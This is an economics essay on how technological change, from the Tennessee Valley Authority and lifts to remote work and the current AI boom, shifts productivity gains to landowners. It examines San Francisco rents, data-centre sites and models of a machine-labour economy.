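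Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, compared the 163 Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) counties with similar counties in the rest of the country, in the rest of the South, and in six regions where Congress had considered similar authorities but never approved them. Between 1940 and 1960, farming and manufacturing jobs each grew about 10 to 12 percentage points faster per decade in the TVA counties. After 1960 the farm job gains reversed completely, while manufacturing jobs kept growing faster than elsewhere until the end of the century.

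Kline and Moretti attribute the difference to agglomeration economies, which are common in manufacturing and rare in farming, so factories kept coming to the valley after the subsidies ended. But the rest of the country lost the same benefits because those factories located in the valley instead. Kline and Moretti estimate that the programme still paid off, with long-run benefits of $23.8 billion against costs of $17.3 billion, because the dams and roads made manufacturing more productive.

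Landowners don't seem to have received much of the gains from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Between 1940 and 2000, neither house prices nor factory wages rose clearly faster in the TVA counties than in the comparison counties. Family incomes did rise, mainly because people moved from farm jobs to better-paid factory jobs. Estimates show a substantial gain in farmland values between 1940 and 1960, but they are too imprecise to rely on.

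Kline and Moretti suggest that workers moved readily and that there were few obstacles to building homes. In the two-city model, rents hardly rise under those conditions, and workers elsewhere share the gain. The valley was a small part of the country, so each worker's share would have been too small to notice. The TVA is therefore a good example of a large local productivity gain that had little effect on housing costs. It is less certain evidence about the effects of electricity alone, because the TVA also built roads and the canal. Kline and Moretti cite work by Kitchens, who found that the TVA's electricity contracts did little for manufacturing output.

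### Lifts and steel frames

Before lifts, few tenants would climb more than about five flights of stairs, and thick load-bearing walls took up much of the ground floor of a tall building. Lifts and steel frames removed both limits in the late nineteenth century. Builders could then substitute capital for land by spending more on construction instead of buying more land. This can make the best plots much more valuable, even though it should make land less scarce.

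Suppose the first floor of a building costs $1.1 million, and each further floor costs $100,000 more than the one below it because the frame has to be stronger and the lifts longer. A floor sells for $3 million in the centre of a city and for $1.5 million further out. Builders keep adding floors until the next one would cost more than it sells for, and because they compete for land, whatever is left after construction costs goes to the landowner.

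| | Central floor price | Central floors | Central plot value | Outlying floor price | Outlying floors | Outlying plot value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lifts, five floors at most | $3.0m | 5 | $8.5m | $1.5m | 5 | $1.0m |
| Lifts, floor prices unchanged | $3.0m | 20 | $19.0m | $1.5m | 5 | $1.0m |
| Lifts, floors $0.3m cheaper | $2.7m | 17 | $13.6m | $1.2m | 2 | $0.1m |
| Lifts, floors $1m cheaper | $2.0m | 10 | $4.5m | $0.5m | 0 | $0 |

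If floor prices stay the same, the central plot more than doubles in value, while the outlying plot gains nothing because nobody would build more than five floors there. If the new towers make floor space slightly cheaper everywhere, the central owner still gains and the outlying owner loses nearly everything. The central owner loses only if a central floor sells for less than about $2.35 million. Manhattan's landowners lost in this way after 1929, when the new towers and the Depression both lowered rents.

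Floor prices can hold up if the new space attracts more people and firms to the city. Ahlfeldt and Barr (2022), in *The economics of skyscrapers*, attribute the growth of tall buildings since the late nineteenth century to cheaper construction at height, urbanisation and rising incomes. In their model, growing cities build more towers, and towers let more people work close together, which makes the city more productive and attracts more people from elsewhere. Height limits make large cities smaller and less productive. Lifts tied office work more closely to city centres because they let thousands of people work within a few minutes' walk of each other.

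In Chicago, taller buildings have only partly offset higher land prices. VoxEU's *Tall buildings and land values* describes how Ahlfeldt and McMillen matched about 1,750 tall structures built since the 1870s to the price of land when they went up. Where land was 1% more expensive, commercial buildings were 0.45% taller. At that rate, a commercial building on land that is twice as expensive would be about 37% taller, and its land cost per floor would still be about 46% higher.

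The 0.45% probably mixes cause and effect, because buyers also pay more for a plot if they expect permission to build a tower there. In their working paper, Ahlfeldt and McMillen report that building height has become more responsive to land prices as construction technology has improved. Height is also more responsive for commercial buildings than for homes, which helps offices outbid homes for central plots.

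### The internet and local wages

*The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) examined how business investment in advanced internet technology was related to wage growth in American counties between 1995 and 2000. Firms all over the country adopted the internet, but this investment was associated with substantial wage growth in only 6% of counties. Those counties already had high incomes, well-educated people, large populations and industries that used a lot of information technology. Advanced internet use accounted for more than half of the gap in wage growth between them and all other counties. Many people in the 1990s had expected the internet to free firms from expensive cities, since a company could send its files to an office anywhere.

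They called the result a puzzle. Big cities have more workers with the right skills, better communications and tougher competition between firms. Greenstein said in CFI.co's *What has the Internet Done for the Economy?* (2012) that each of these explanations was plausible and probably explained part of the pattern, but that none could explain all of it. The study covers only five years at the start of the technology's spread, when the firms that knew how to use it were mostly in a few places, so it cannot rule out later gains elsewhere.

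Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh (2022), in *Urban-Biased Growth*, found that American wages have grown fastest in dense places since 1980, and that the link between density and pay has become nearly twice as strong. They attribute the whole change to large business-services firms that use a lot of IT. They argue that cheaper IT helps large firms most, and that the large firms in business services are mostly in dense cities. In their model, falling IT prices account for about 75% of the stronger link.

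Suppose workers in a place ten times as dense as another earned 12% more in 1980 and earn 25% more now. Their relative pay would have risen by about 12%. If outsiders kept bidding for homes there until higher prices cancelled out the extra pay, and housing took a third of their budget, housing costs there would have risen by about 36% relative to the sparser place. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because some of the best-paid workers moved to big cities over the same period. None of these studies measured land values directly.

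### Computers and the cost of living

Expensive land also affects where firms use computers. A computer costs about the same in New York as in a small town, but a bookkeeper in New York needs higher pay to cover the rent. New York employers therefore have more to gain by replacing the bookkeeper with a computer. Jan Eeckhout, Christoph Hedtrich and Roberto Pinheiro tested this idea with records of IT spending at more than 200,000 American business sites in 2015, according to the American Economic Association article *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026).

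Firms in expensive cities spent more on IT per worker, and routine office jobs such as bookkeeping and data entry declined fastest there. Expensive cities had a larger share of these jobs than cheap ones in 1990, but a smaller share by 2015.

Eeckhout and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.5 between IT and routine office workers, and of 0.87 between IT and professionals such as scientists and engineers. If a city's wages are 20% higher and IT costs the same, firms there use about 58% more IT for each routine worker, but only 17% more for each professional. IT prices fell by 65% between 1990 and 2015. At unchanged wages, that would make firms spend almost five times as much on IT for each dollar they pay routine workers, but about 13% less for each dollar they pay professionals.

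The fall in computer prices explains only about 30% of the extra decline of routine jobs in expensive cities. Still, computers reduced the need for land in productive cities by replacing people who would have needed homes there. They also raised it by making those cities' professionals more valuable. The second effect appears to have been stronger, since pay in dense places grew so much faster. Professionals can also outbid the remaining clerks for the same homes. Hedtrich expects AI to have its largest effects in expensive cities for the same reason.

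### Remote work and house prices

Remote work separates homes from offices more completely than the railway did. In the United States, the share of employees working from home at least part of the time rose from 7% in 2019 to 30% in December 2023. Real house prices rose by 18.9% over those four years.

*Housing Demand and Remote Work* (Mondragon and Wieland 2022, results revised May 2025) estimates how much of the rise in house prices was due to remote work. Across 893 metropolitan areas and smaller towns, prices rose most after the pandemic began in places where many people already worked remotely because of their occupations or surroundings. Prices had not been growing faster in those places before 2020.

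House prices had risen by 1.72% more in places where the share of fully remote workers in 2023 was one percentage point higher. About half of that came from people moving in, which raises prices in one place and holds them down in another. Mondragon and Wieland removed this half by tracking moves in a 5% sample of American credit records. The remaining 0.92% reflects people wanting more space wherever they live. Multiplying it by the 12.9% of workers who did not commute in 2023 gives a national price rise of 11.9%, more than half of the total.

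Several details support this explanation. Home rents rose about as much as prices, so buyers were not simply speculating. Commercial rents fell in the same places, which would not happen if a local boom had raised demand for everything. Large homes gained 40% more than small ones. The effect persisted through 2023, after lockdowns, stimulus payments and very low interest rates had ended.

The national figure is less certain than the local comparison. About 4.5% of workers were already fully remote before the pandemic, and comparing cities can't directly show what would have happened if nobody had started working from home. Mondragon and Wieland report that some economists who modelled the whole country found a smaller effect, while others found one about as large.

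### Why remote workers still need land

In the one-centre city described earlier, each kilometre between home and work costs $1,000 a year. A worker who goes in three days a week instead of five pays $600 per kilometre. If the city's radius stayed the same, a central plot would earn $9,000 a year more than one at the edge, instead of $15,000. The gap can narrow because central rents fall or because outer rents rise. In practice outer rents rose, because people who work at home want a room to work in.

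*The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences* (Davis, Ghent and Gregory, 2020) models a city in which workers divide their time between home and the office. Before the pandemic, about 40% of American workers sometimes worked from home, but only about 5% mainly did so. Davis and colleagues concluded that working at home and working at the office complement each other. People concentrate better at home and start joint projects more easily in the office, so most still have to live within reach of it.

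They then asked what would happen if days worked at home quadrupled. In the short-run results, the amount of space is fixed, while in the later results, builders can add homes but not remove offices.

| Change since before the pandemic | Short run | After new building |
|---|---|---|
| Office rents in the centre | −7% | −7% |
| Rents for homes near the centre | +17% | +13% |
| Rents for homes in the outer suburbs | +28% | +23% |

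The short-run rents correspond to home prices 14% higher near the centre and 24% higher in the outer suburbs. Home office space roughly quadruples. Offices become slightly less productive because fewer people meet there. Incomes rise, most for graduates, because a larger share of them can work remotely. The ratio of graduates' income to other workers' income rises from 1.61 to 1.87.

The fourfold increase is an assumption based on surveys. The model can produce it only if working from home became, relative to office work, 82% more productive for graduates and 48% more productive for other workers. Nobody measured such a jump directly. Matthew Delventhal and Andrii Parkhomenko have argued instead that people became less averse to working from home. If they are right, much of the rise in home prices came from a change in taste rather than a gain in output, so it is weaker evidence of who captures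 productivity gains.

Some workers left expensive cities altogether. Brueckner, Kahn and Lin (2021), in *A New Spatial Hedonic Equilibrium in the Emerging Work-from-Home Economy?*, found that remote work lowered house prices and rents in highly productive counties, as people kept their jobs and moved somewhere cheaper. It also reduced the premium for living near jobs within each city. Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2024), in *Winners and Losers from the Work-from-Home Technology Boon*, found that cheap housing attracted these movers more than pleasant surroundings did, because they wanted more space. The landowners who gained were therefore often in places that had not become more productive.

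### Offices

Office owners lost far more than one might expect from a 7% fall in rents. Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimate in *Work from Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse* that remote work cut the long-run value of New York City's office buildings by 46%. They put the loss across all American office markets at $556.8 billion.

A small fall in rent can cause a much larger fall in a building's value because most of the building's costs stay the same. Suppose a block collects $100 in rent, costs $50 to run, and sells for 20 times the remaining $50, or $1,000. If rents fall by 7% and a sixth of the space is empty, it collects $77.50. Only $27.50 is left after costs, so the block is worth $550, or 45% less. Buyers who now consider offices riskier will pay even less.

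The losses fell mainly on older and plainer buildings. Firms that needed less space moved to better offices, which protected the best buildings. When nobody wants an old block as offices, the plot is worth what it would sell for in another use, minus the cost of conversion or demolition. If that use is housing, remote work has made it more valuable. Many office owners can't benefit, because planning rules forbid homes on the site or the building is too deep to give every flat a window.

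Cities that tax property also lose revenue when offices lose value. Columbia Business School describes the danger of an "urban doom loop", in which a city responds by cutting services or raising taxes, more firms leave, and office values fall again. This could lower the price of all central land, including land under buildings that are still full.

Nationally, housing gained much more value than offices lost. American homes were worth about $30 trillion in 2019, so a rise of 11.9% would be roughly $3.6 trillion, more than six times the estimated loss on offices. Both the gain and the loss include the value of buildings as well as land.

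Renters who cannot work remotely pay part of the increase in housing costs. A nurse or a cook gains almost nothing from better video calls but has to compete for homes with people who now want an extra room to work in. If rents rose by about 12% because of remote work, as house prices did, a household that spends a third of its budget on rent would be about 4% worse off.

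## What the AI boom has done to rents and prices so far

AI can raise land values through three channels. The companies that make it hire well-paid staff and enrich their employees and investors, who then bid for homes nearby. Firms that use it may become more productive and draw workers to their cities, as in the two-city model. And the companies that run AI models need sites for data centres, the buildings that house their computers. Most of the evidence so far concerns the first channel, and most of it comes from San Francisco.

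### Rents in San Francisco

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, have their headquarters in San Francisco. *AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery*, a 2026 slide deck by the city's chief economist, Ted Egan, shows that the city received about 60% of American venture capital for AI between 2023 and 2025. It also shows that rents there are now the highest and fastest-growing among the 100 largest American cities.

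Published figures for the rise in San Francisco rents differ by a factor of four. For October 2026, the listing site Realtor.com reported a rise of 6.3% in a year (Carbonaro, *US rents rise for first time in more than three years*, 2026), while another listing site, Zumper, reported 26.2% (La Vie Zine, *San Francisco rents soar 26% to record heights*, 2026). Zumper's November figures were almost the same (Wang, *加州4城市躋身全美十大租金最高城市*, 2026). Figures from Apartments.com and Apartment List fall in between (CoStar Group, *Apartments.com Releases Multifamily Rent Growth Report for November 2026*, 2026; Apartment List, *San Francisco Rent Report*, 2026).

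| Site and month (2026) | Area | Homes | Monthly rent | Rise over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zumper, November | City | One-bedroom | $4,410 | 26% |
| Apartment List, June | City | All sizes | $3,446 | 16.9% |
| Apartments.com, November | San Francisco without San Jose or the East Bay | Apartments | not given | 12.9% |
| Realtor.com, October | Metropolitan area | Studio to two-bedroom | $3,094 | 6.3% |

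Much of the difference comes from the area measured. The city has about 826,000 residents, while the metropolitan area, which includes Oakland and many suburbs, has more than four million. If a quarter of the metropolitan area's listings are in the city, and rents rise by 17% there and 3% elsewhere, the metropolitan average rises by only 6.5%.

The mix of homes on the market also affects Zumper's figure, which is the median asking rent of whatever landlords are advertising that month. ABC7 San Francisco's *'A million dollars over asking'* (2026) reports that active listings in the city fell by about 30% in the year to July, partly because more tenants stayed where they were. Suppose nine flats are on the market at rents from $2,800 to $4,400, in steps of $200. If the three cheapest are no longer listed because their tenants stay, the median rises by 8%, although no landlord has raised a rent.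 Apartment List avoids most of this problem by comparing rents for the same homes over time, so its 16.9% is probably a better guide to the city than Zumper's 26%. Its figure is older, though, and rents kept rising after June.

Neither explanation fits the figure in *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded* (Hong, 2026), which gives a Zillow average rent of $4,600 for the metropolitan area in August, up more than $1,000 in a year. That is far above Realtor.com's figure for October, so the Zillow average may cover only the city or include many more large homes.

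These figures also overstate what the typical tenant pays, because they describe homes on the market. San Francisco limits rent increases for many sitting tenants, but landlords can generally charge new tenants the market rent. ABC7 San Francisco describes a biotech worker who pays $3,250 for a rent-controlled flat, while similar flats often cost over $1,000 more. If a fifth of the city's rented homes changed tenants in a year at rents 20% higher, and everyone else paid 2% more, the average rent paid would rise by 5.6%. Landlords have therefore collected only part of the increase so far, but anyone buying a block of flats today will pay for the higher rents expected from future tenants.

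Part of the rise is a recovery. The city lost more than 60,000 residents between 2020 and 2022, and its population began to grow again only in 2024. Zumper's median rent for a one-bedroom flat was about $3,700 in 2019. Consumer prices have risen by more than a quarter since then, so after inflation the current median of $4,410 is a little lower than the 2019 figure.

Still, the increase has been very fast, while rents in most of the country have hardly moved. Apartment List's *National Rent Report* put the national median rent 0.5% higher in November than a year earlier. Close to two-thirds of San Francisco's residents are tenants (Mission Local, 2026), and in September Mayor Daniel Lurie declared a "rent emergency" (Gilman, 2026).

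### More money and fewer jobs

In the two-city model, rents rise because a productive city attracts more workers, but San Francisco's AI boom began differently. Egan compares it with the city's two earlier technology booms.

| | 1997–2000 | 2011–13 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital in the Bay Area (2025 dollars) | about $130 billion | about $65 billion | $405.5 billion |
| Change in the city's tech jobs | +17,175 | +19,800 | −17,900 |
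| Change in all the city's jobs | +42,300 | +87,100 | −46,900 |

Investors put in about six times as much money as in 2011–13, yet the city lost jobs. Egan gives two main reasons. AI companies employ fewer people and spend more on equipment than earlier tech firms did. The rest of the city's tech industry was also shrinking, and he thinks AI is probably part of the cause.

San Francisco's job losses had ended by the time rents took off. Redfin's chief economist, Daryl Fairweather, told CNN that the real jump in housing demand appeared in the data in spring 2026. The city's employment was growing again by then, though most of the new jobs over the previous year were in health care and tourism, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office's *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2026). The same report found that asking rents rose 14% between March and July.

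A fairly small number of newcomers can produce a rise this large because most tenants are not looking for a home at any given time. If a fifth of the city's roughly 230,000 rented homes come on the market in a year, and searchers cut their demand by only 0.5% when rents rise by 1%, about 4,000 extra households looking for a home would raise rents on those homes by 17%. The 0.5% figure is in line with Finlay and Williams's finding that households are reluctant to give up space. Anthropic's staff alone grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026, according to *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026). Not all of them live in the city, but OpenAI and many smaller companies have also been hiring, and the largest AI companies require most employees to come to the office at least some of the time.

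Tenants' incomes also affect rents. Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'*, an NPR report, describes an influx of people in their twenties who can easily afford $10,000 a month. This fits the San Francisco Fed's finding that growth in average income goes with higher prices but hardly any more homes. A healthcare worker in the NPR report wanted a two-bedroom flat but settled for one bedroom after seeing other applicants bid up rents by $500 at a time. Many local tenants like him are paying higher rents because of the boom, although it has not raised their incomes.

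### House prices at the top and the bottom

Home prices have risen too, and rose quickly in 2026. The Controller's Office reports that Zillow's index for the city was growing at a double-digit annual rate in the summer, while prices across California were falling. Figures from estate agents are higher. Hong cites a 17% rise in the price of single-family homes, and Kaufman a 29% rise in their median price. A median can rise because expensive homes make up more of the sales, and NPR reports that the price spikes are concentrated in a few upscale neighbourhoods.

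Stories about homes selling for $1 million over the asking price are weaker evidence of rising prices than they seem, because sellers in San Francisco often advertise a home for far less than they expect to get. One buyer told CNN of houses listed at $990,000 that sold for $2.5 million.

The best-known attempt to link house prices to AI is Redfin's *Bay Area Luxury Home Prices Have Jumped 13% Since Launch of ChatGPT* (2026). Redfin, a property brokerage, sorted the Bay Area's ZIP codes by price and compared price growth before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Over the two years after the launch, prices rose by 13.4% in the luxury areas, where homes sold for $3.1 million to $7.6 million, and by 6.3% in the group just below. They fell by 3.8% in the cheapest areas, where homes cost $535,000 to $615,000. *AI is quietly splitting the housing market in two* (Angelo, 2026) reports that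 prices grew by about 20% in every group between 2020 and 2022.

Consumer prices rose by roughly 6% in the two years after the launch. After inflation, only the most expensive areas gained much value, the next group stayed flat, and the cheapest lost about a tenth of their value. This looks more like a small group of buyers competing for a small number of homes than a general rise in pay across the city.

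Other factors could also explain the split. Mortgage rates rose sharply in 2022, which hurt buyers who needed large loans more than buyers with cash. Fairweather also noted that many of the cheapest homes need major repairs or are flats with high monthly fees. To test for such general causes, Redfin looked at New York and Los Angeles. In New York, prices grew more slowly in luxury areas than in any other group. In Los Angeles, luxury areas did slightly better than the rest, but not by a meaningful margin. Redfin cautions that the link between AI and luxury prices isn't strictly causal, but argues that AI is a likely factor because the pattern doesn't appear in places with less AI wealth.

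Two comparison cities are few, and expensive homes have also outperformed cheaper ones in several places that have little to do with AI. In the Tampa area, luxury sales rose 35.5% in the first half of 2026 while sales of mid-priced homes fell 5.1%, according to a Jamaica Gleaner business report (2026). Nashville and Detroit had similar splits. Rising share prices probably explain some of this, since they enrich wealthy buyers everywhere. These figures count sales and Redfin's describe prices, so they don't contradict each other, but they make it harder to attribute the whole 13.4% to AI. Redfin's two-year period also ended well before demand jumped in 2026, so its analysis can't show how large the effect has since become.

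Larger down payments also suggest that AI wealth is reaching the housing market. The median buyer in San Francisco, San Mateo and Santa Clara counties now pays 25% of the price upfront, up from 20% to 21% in 2020–22, according to a Realtor.com analysis reported in La Vie Zine's *AI wealth is already changing San Francisco's housing market* (2026). An extra five points on the region's $1.33 million median home is more than $60,000. In nearby counties with fewer AI employers, the median stayed at 20%, though higher mortgage rates alone would have encouraged larger down payments there too. But the increase began just before people started using AI widely in 2023, so older tech fortunes must have contributed.

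### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed its shares on a stock exchange on 3 December 2026, after press reports in October that the listing could value it at up to $2 trillion. A listing eventually lets employees who own shares sell them to anyone, but they usually have to wait some months before they can sell all of them. House sales also take weeks to complete, so the price data can't yet show the listing's full effect.

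The economists Barney Hartman-Glaser, Mark Thibodeau and Jiro Yoshida studied earlier stock market listings by California companies and found that house prices rose near the companies' headquarters. Most of those companies were far smaller than Anthropic, so the results are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

Hong reports a Redfin estimate that current and former OpenAI employees could own shares worth about $135 billion after tax, and Anthropic employees another $63 billion. Together, these shares would be worth nearly a third as much as all the homes in the San Francisco metropolitan area, which implies that the homes are worth about $600 billion. But only a few per cent of homes change hands each year. At 3%, a year's sales would come to $18 billion, less than a tenth of the value of the employees' shares. The employees could therefore raise prices a lot by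 spending a small part of their wealth on housing, particularly if they all want the same neighbourhoods.

Employees of both companies have already used signing bonuses to buy homes, according to Inman (2026), and owners who expect many rich buyers have reason to wait for a higher price. As with the canal in the earlier example, much of the effect on prices may come before the event.

The shares' value depends on the profits investors expect AI companies to earn from customers around the world. San Francisco's landowners are therefore collecting, in advance, part of a gain that may occur mostly elsewhere. If profits are lower than expected, the shares and the homes could both lose value, as Chicago's land did after 1836.

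### Empty offices and scarce homes

AI companies need offices as well as homes for their staff, but San Francisco had plenty of empty offices. OpenAI and Anthropic have each leased about a million square feet in two years. The property firm CBRE put the city's office vacancy rate at 29.7% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 34.7% a year earlier, according to The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026). AI companies had accounted for 30% of leasing since 2023. Two other property firms' figures differ by a few points, but all three are above 25%. With that much empty space, most office owners are in a weak position to raise rents, so the boom has so far mainly reduced vacancies.

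Housing has much less slack. San Francisco added a net 2,669 homes in 2025, about 26% below its ten-year average and well under 1% of its housing stock. By the end of that year, it had authorised or expected only about 12% of the homes it is supposed to plan for between 2023 and 2030.

In December 2025 the city adopted the Family Zoning Plan, which allows denser housing in more areas. Most recent construction had been in the eastern neighbourhoods, with little in the north and west. The Controller's Office found no sustained rise in housing permits by June 2026, but six months is too short to judge the plan, since Auckland's rezoning took years to affect rents. Economists disagree about how much building rules explain high prices, but new homes take time to plan and build, so the rezoning could hardly have prevented the jump in rents in 2026.

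Higher rents may eventually lead to more building. The Controller's Office has several times called rising rents a "bright spot", according to Mission Local, and supporters of new housing argue that developers won't build without them. That argument is sound but incomplete, because owners of rezoned plots gain well before tenants do, as in the earlier rezoning example.

### Why Seattle has not boomed

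According to a Redfin comparison reported by Inman, San Francisco's median sale price rose 6% over a year to $1.6 million, while Seattle's fell 3.6% to $809,000. Sales rose 8.5% in San Francisco and fell 9.1% in Seattle, where the number of homes on the market rose almost 17%. Seattle also has a large tech industry, so a general tech boom should have helped it too. Redfin attributes the difference to the way AI is changing tech jobs.

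The comparison is only suggestive, because Seattle's market could have weakened for other reasons. But it matches what happened inside San Francisco, where older tech companies cut staff while AI companies expanded. The two-city model also predicts this pattern if a technology moves demand for workers from one place to another. Counting San Francisco's gains without Seattle's losses would overstate how much AI has raised American urban land values.

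### Sites for data centres

Data centres have pushed some land to prices normally found only in the middle of large cities. In late 2025 an investment firm paid $615 million for 97 acres in Leesburg, Northern Virginia, or about $6.3 million an acre. Before adjusting for inflation, that is more than Albouy and colleagues' average of $5.3 million an acre for the core New York area in 2005–2010. Sites elsewhere are far cheaper. In 2025 investors paid $51 million for about 2,000 acres of desert west of Phoenix, Arizona, as a data-centre site, or roughly $25,000 an acre.

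The prices can differ so much because developers will pay more for land that can get power sooner. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre costs $4 billion, including its chips, and stands on 50 acres. The land would cost about $317 million at the Leesburg price and $1.3 million at the Arizona price. If the finished centre would earn 10% a year on the $4 billion, each year spent waiting for a grid connection costs its owner $400 million. A developer would therefore pay up to $8 million an acre more for a plot that could have power a year sooner.

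Connecting a data centre to the grid can take years in the busiest areas, so a plot beside a substation with spare capacity can be extremely valuable, while a similar plot a few miles away is worth little more than farmland. Buyers are paying mainly for the power, but the landowner collects the premium because the connection comes with the site. If utilities could connect new sites quickly, most of that premium would disappear. Factories that ran on water power depended on riverside sites in the same way.

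Data centres also take up very little land. At half an acre per megawatt, as in the example, 100 gigawatts of data centres would cover 50,000 acres. Even ten times that area would be less than 0.1% of American farmland. Data centres employ few people once they are running, so they don't attract thousands of residents who would bid up nearby rents. Some landowners have made fortunes, but demand for data centre sites is unlikely to have much effect on the total value of land.

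### Where AI is used

None of this evidence measures how land values change in a city whose law firms, hospitals or factories become more productive by using AI. This effect matters most for a general-purpose technology, because far more people will use AI than will work for the companies that make it.

National rents show no sign of an AI effect so far. The latest yearly increase is 0.1% according to Realtor.com, 0.5% according to Apartment List and 1.6% according to Apartments.com. These figures are weak evidence either way, because larger forces could easily hide any effect of AI. Rents have begun to rise slightly, which Carbonaro attributes mainly to high mortgage rates that keep people renting, while a large number of new apartments has been holding rents down.

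The effect would also be hard to see in a single city. Hornbeck and Moretti's estimates imply that if AI raised total factor productivity by 1% more in one city than in others, rents there would be about 1.5% higher after a decade or two. San Francisco rents rose by twice that in May 2026 alone.

A proper test would need land prices that exclude buildings and a measure of how much firms in each metropolitan area use AI, which the Census Bureau's business surveys could help provide. Researchers would have to leave out San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle, where the performance of technology companies would dominate the results. They would also need wages for each education group after housing costs, to find out how much of any gain renters keep.

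Researchers could predict each area's use of AI from its mix of occupations before 2022, much as Hornbeck and Moretti predicted productivity from industries. But the office jobs most exposed to AI are often ones that can be done from home. Remote work moved house prices in those places after 2020, and a careless comparison would attribute those price changes to AI. It is also uncertain whether AI raises or lowers rents. If employers use it mainly to do the same work with fewer people, rents in cities full of office workers could fall even as their firms become more productive.

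## What happens to land if machines do most of the work

In all the cases so far, people did most of the work. When a technology made workers more valuable, employers couldn't manufacture more of them, so workers could claim a large part of most gains. If AI and robots could do nearly everything people do, companies could build more workers, and land would be one of the few things nobody could make more of. Several economists conclude that landowners would then collect most of the gain, and eventually all of it.

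### Why land gains when labour can be manufactured

Suppose a country's output is:

Y = A × X^(1 − θ) × T^θ

Y is output, A is productivity and T is the fixed amount of land. X is everything companies can make more of, such as robots, computers and buildings, and each unit of X takes one unit of output to make. θ is land's share of output, set here to 0.2, which is higher than in a real rich country but keeps the arithmetic simple.

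Companies add X as long as another unit produces more than it costs. When they stop, the cost of X equals 1 − θ of output, or 80%. Competition lets the suppliers of X recover that cost and nothing more. The other 20% is all that remains after the country replaces the X it used up, and it goes to landowners. Solving for output gives:

Y = T × (1 − θ)^((1 − θ)/θ) × A^(1/θ)

When θ is 0.2, output grows with the fifth power of A, so a 10% rise in A multiplies X, output and land rent by 1.1^5, or about 1.61.

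| | Output | Cost of X | Land rent | Profit for suppliers of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| A rises 10%, same amount of X | 110 | 80 | 22 | 8 |
| After companies build more X | 161 | 129 | 32 | 0 |

Suppliers of X collect four-fifths of the gain at first. Their profit attracts more production of X until the profit is gone. If X were human workers, whose number is more or less fixed, the process would stop at the second row and they would keep most of the gain as higher pay.

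Once machines can do the same jobs, nobody will pay a person more than the machine costs. In the third row, an hour of human work buys the same goods as before, but a plot of land costs 61% more. By Albouy's figures, land rent is about 8% of a typical household's spending, so renters would be about 5% worse off, which is slightly more than full capture, in an economy that had grown by 61%.

Some of what is left over goes to investors instead of landowners, because robots last for years and the people who finance them expect interest. That interest is part of the cost of X. If it makes up a quarter of that cost, investors receive as much income as landowners, both before and after the productivity gain.

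### Machines as substitutes for workers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz model output as depending on capital and on the sum of human and machine labour, so one unit of machine labour replaces exactly one unit of human labour.

Suppose 100 workers earn $50,000 each, the owners of the buildings and equipment earn $5 million in total, and the two groups always split output equally. A company then adds one robot that does a worker's job. The robot earns its owner about $50,000. It also makes labour slightly less scarce, which lowers each worker's pay by about $250, or $25,000 in total. The owners of the buildings and equipment gain almost exactly that amount without doing anything new.

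Over a longer period, companies can build more equipment as well as more robots. If both grow at the same rate, wages stay the same. Workers can buy as much as before, but their share of income shrinks towards zero as the economy grows.

Land changes this result because nobody can build more of it. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that land or other natural resources would eventually limit growth, real wages would fall, and the owners of those resources would "absorb all the rents". Workers could lose even if factories needed no land, because rich people would outbid them for homes near the city centre. Workers would then have to live further out and spend more time commuting.

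Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, modelled people and machines as two populations that compete for the same fixed supply of land and energy. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that superhuman intelligences could claim so much of these resources that ordinary people could no longer afford to live. They call this part of their work speculative.

Others expect land to gain much sooner, without such extreme assumptions. Doucet points to the AI millionaires bidding up property in San Francisco and Seoul, and to the economist Adam Ozimek's argument that land will gain value in the age of AI. Rising prices in two cities full of AI and chip companies are evidence for the local effect, but they are little evidence of what would happen in a country where machines do most of the work.

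### How long it would take for land to become scarce

The economy could take a long time to reach the end state that the derivation describes. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, accept that all income would presumably go to the owners of natural resources eventually, if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. They expect the income to go to the owners of machines and companies until then.

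Only about 5% of the world's income goes to owners of natural resources today, and Trammell and Patel see few signs of an increase. They note that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and they expect both to matter less. The very rich might compete for the world's most beautiful beach, but they will have no interest in ordinary houses around Kansas City.

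This fits the second row of the table, where suppliers of X take most of the gain until production catches up. If θ is 0.05 instead of 0.2, they take 95% of the gain at first. After a 10% rise in A, X would have to grow almost sevenfold before landowners received the rest.

A figure of 5% may be too low for rich countries, since the estimates of American urban land values discussed earlier imply rents of about 5% to 9% of GDP. But even at 9%, other owners could gain a great deal before landowners do.

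Solar panels need about 25 acres to supply an average of one megawatt, so panels on half of America's farmland would produce roughly 35 times as much electricity as the country uses now. At 3% growth a year, electricity use would take about 120 years to reach that level. If it doubled every two years, as it might if robots built the power plants, it would take about ten. Whether land becomes scarce soon therefore depends mostly on how fast a machine economy would grow, and forecasts of that differ enormously. Scarcity could also be delayed because nuclear plants need far less land than solar panels, and Trammell and Patel think companies could eventually put machines at sea or in space.

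### Other scarce things

An opinion piece in Fair Observer draws a more general lesson from George: productivity gains go to the owners of whatever is scarce, and what is scarce can change. In an AI economy it could be chips, electricity connections or the best AI models, especially if only a few companies control them.

Suppose one company supplies all of X in the example above. It would make the most money by charging 25% more than X costs to make. Other companies would use only 26 units of X instead of 80, and output would fall from 100 to 41. Land rent would drop from 20 to about 8, and the monopolist would earn about 7. Landowners would lose nearly twice as much as the monopolist gained, because the high price would leave fewer machines on their land. They would still receive slightly more than half of the gain from any later rise in A, because rent and profit would increase by the same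 percentage.

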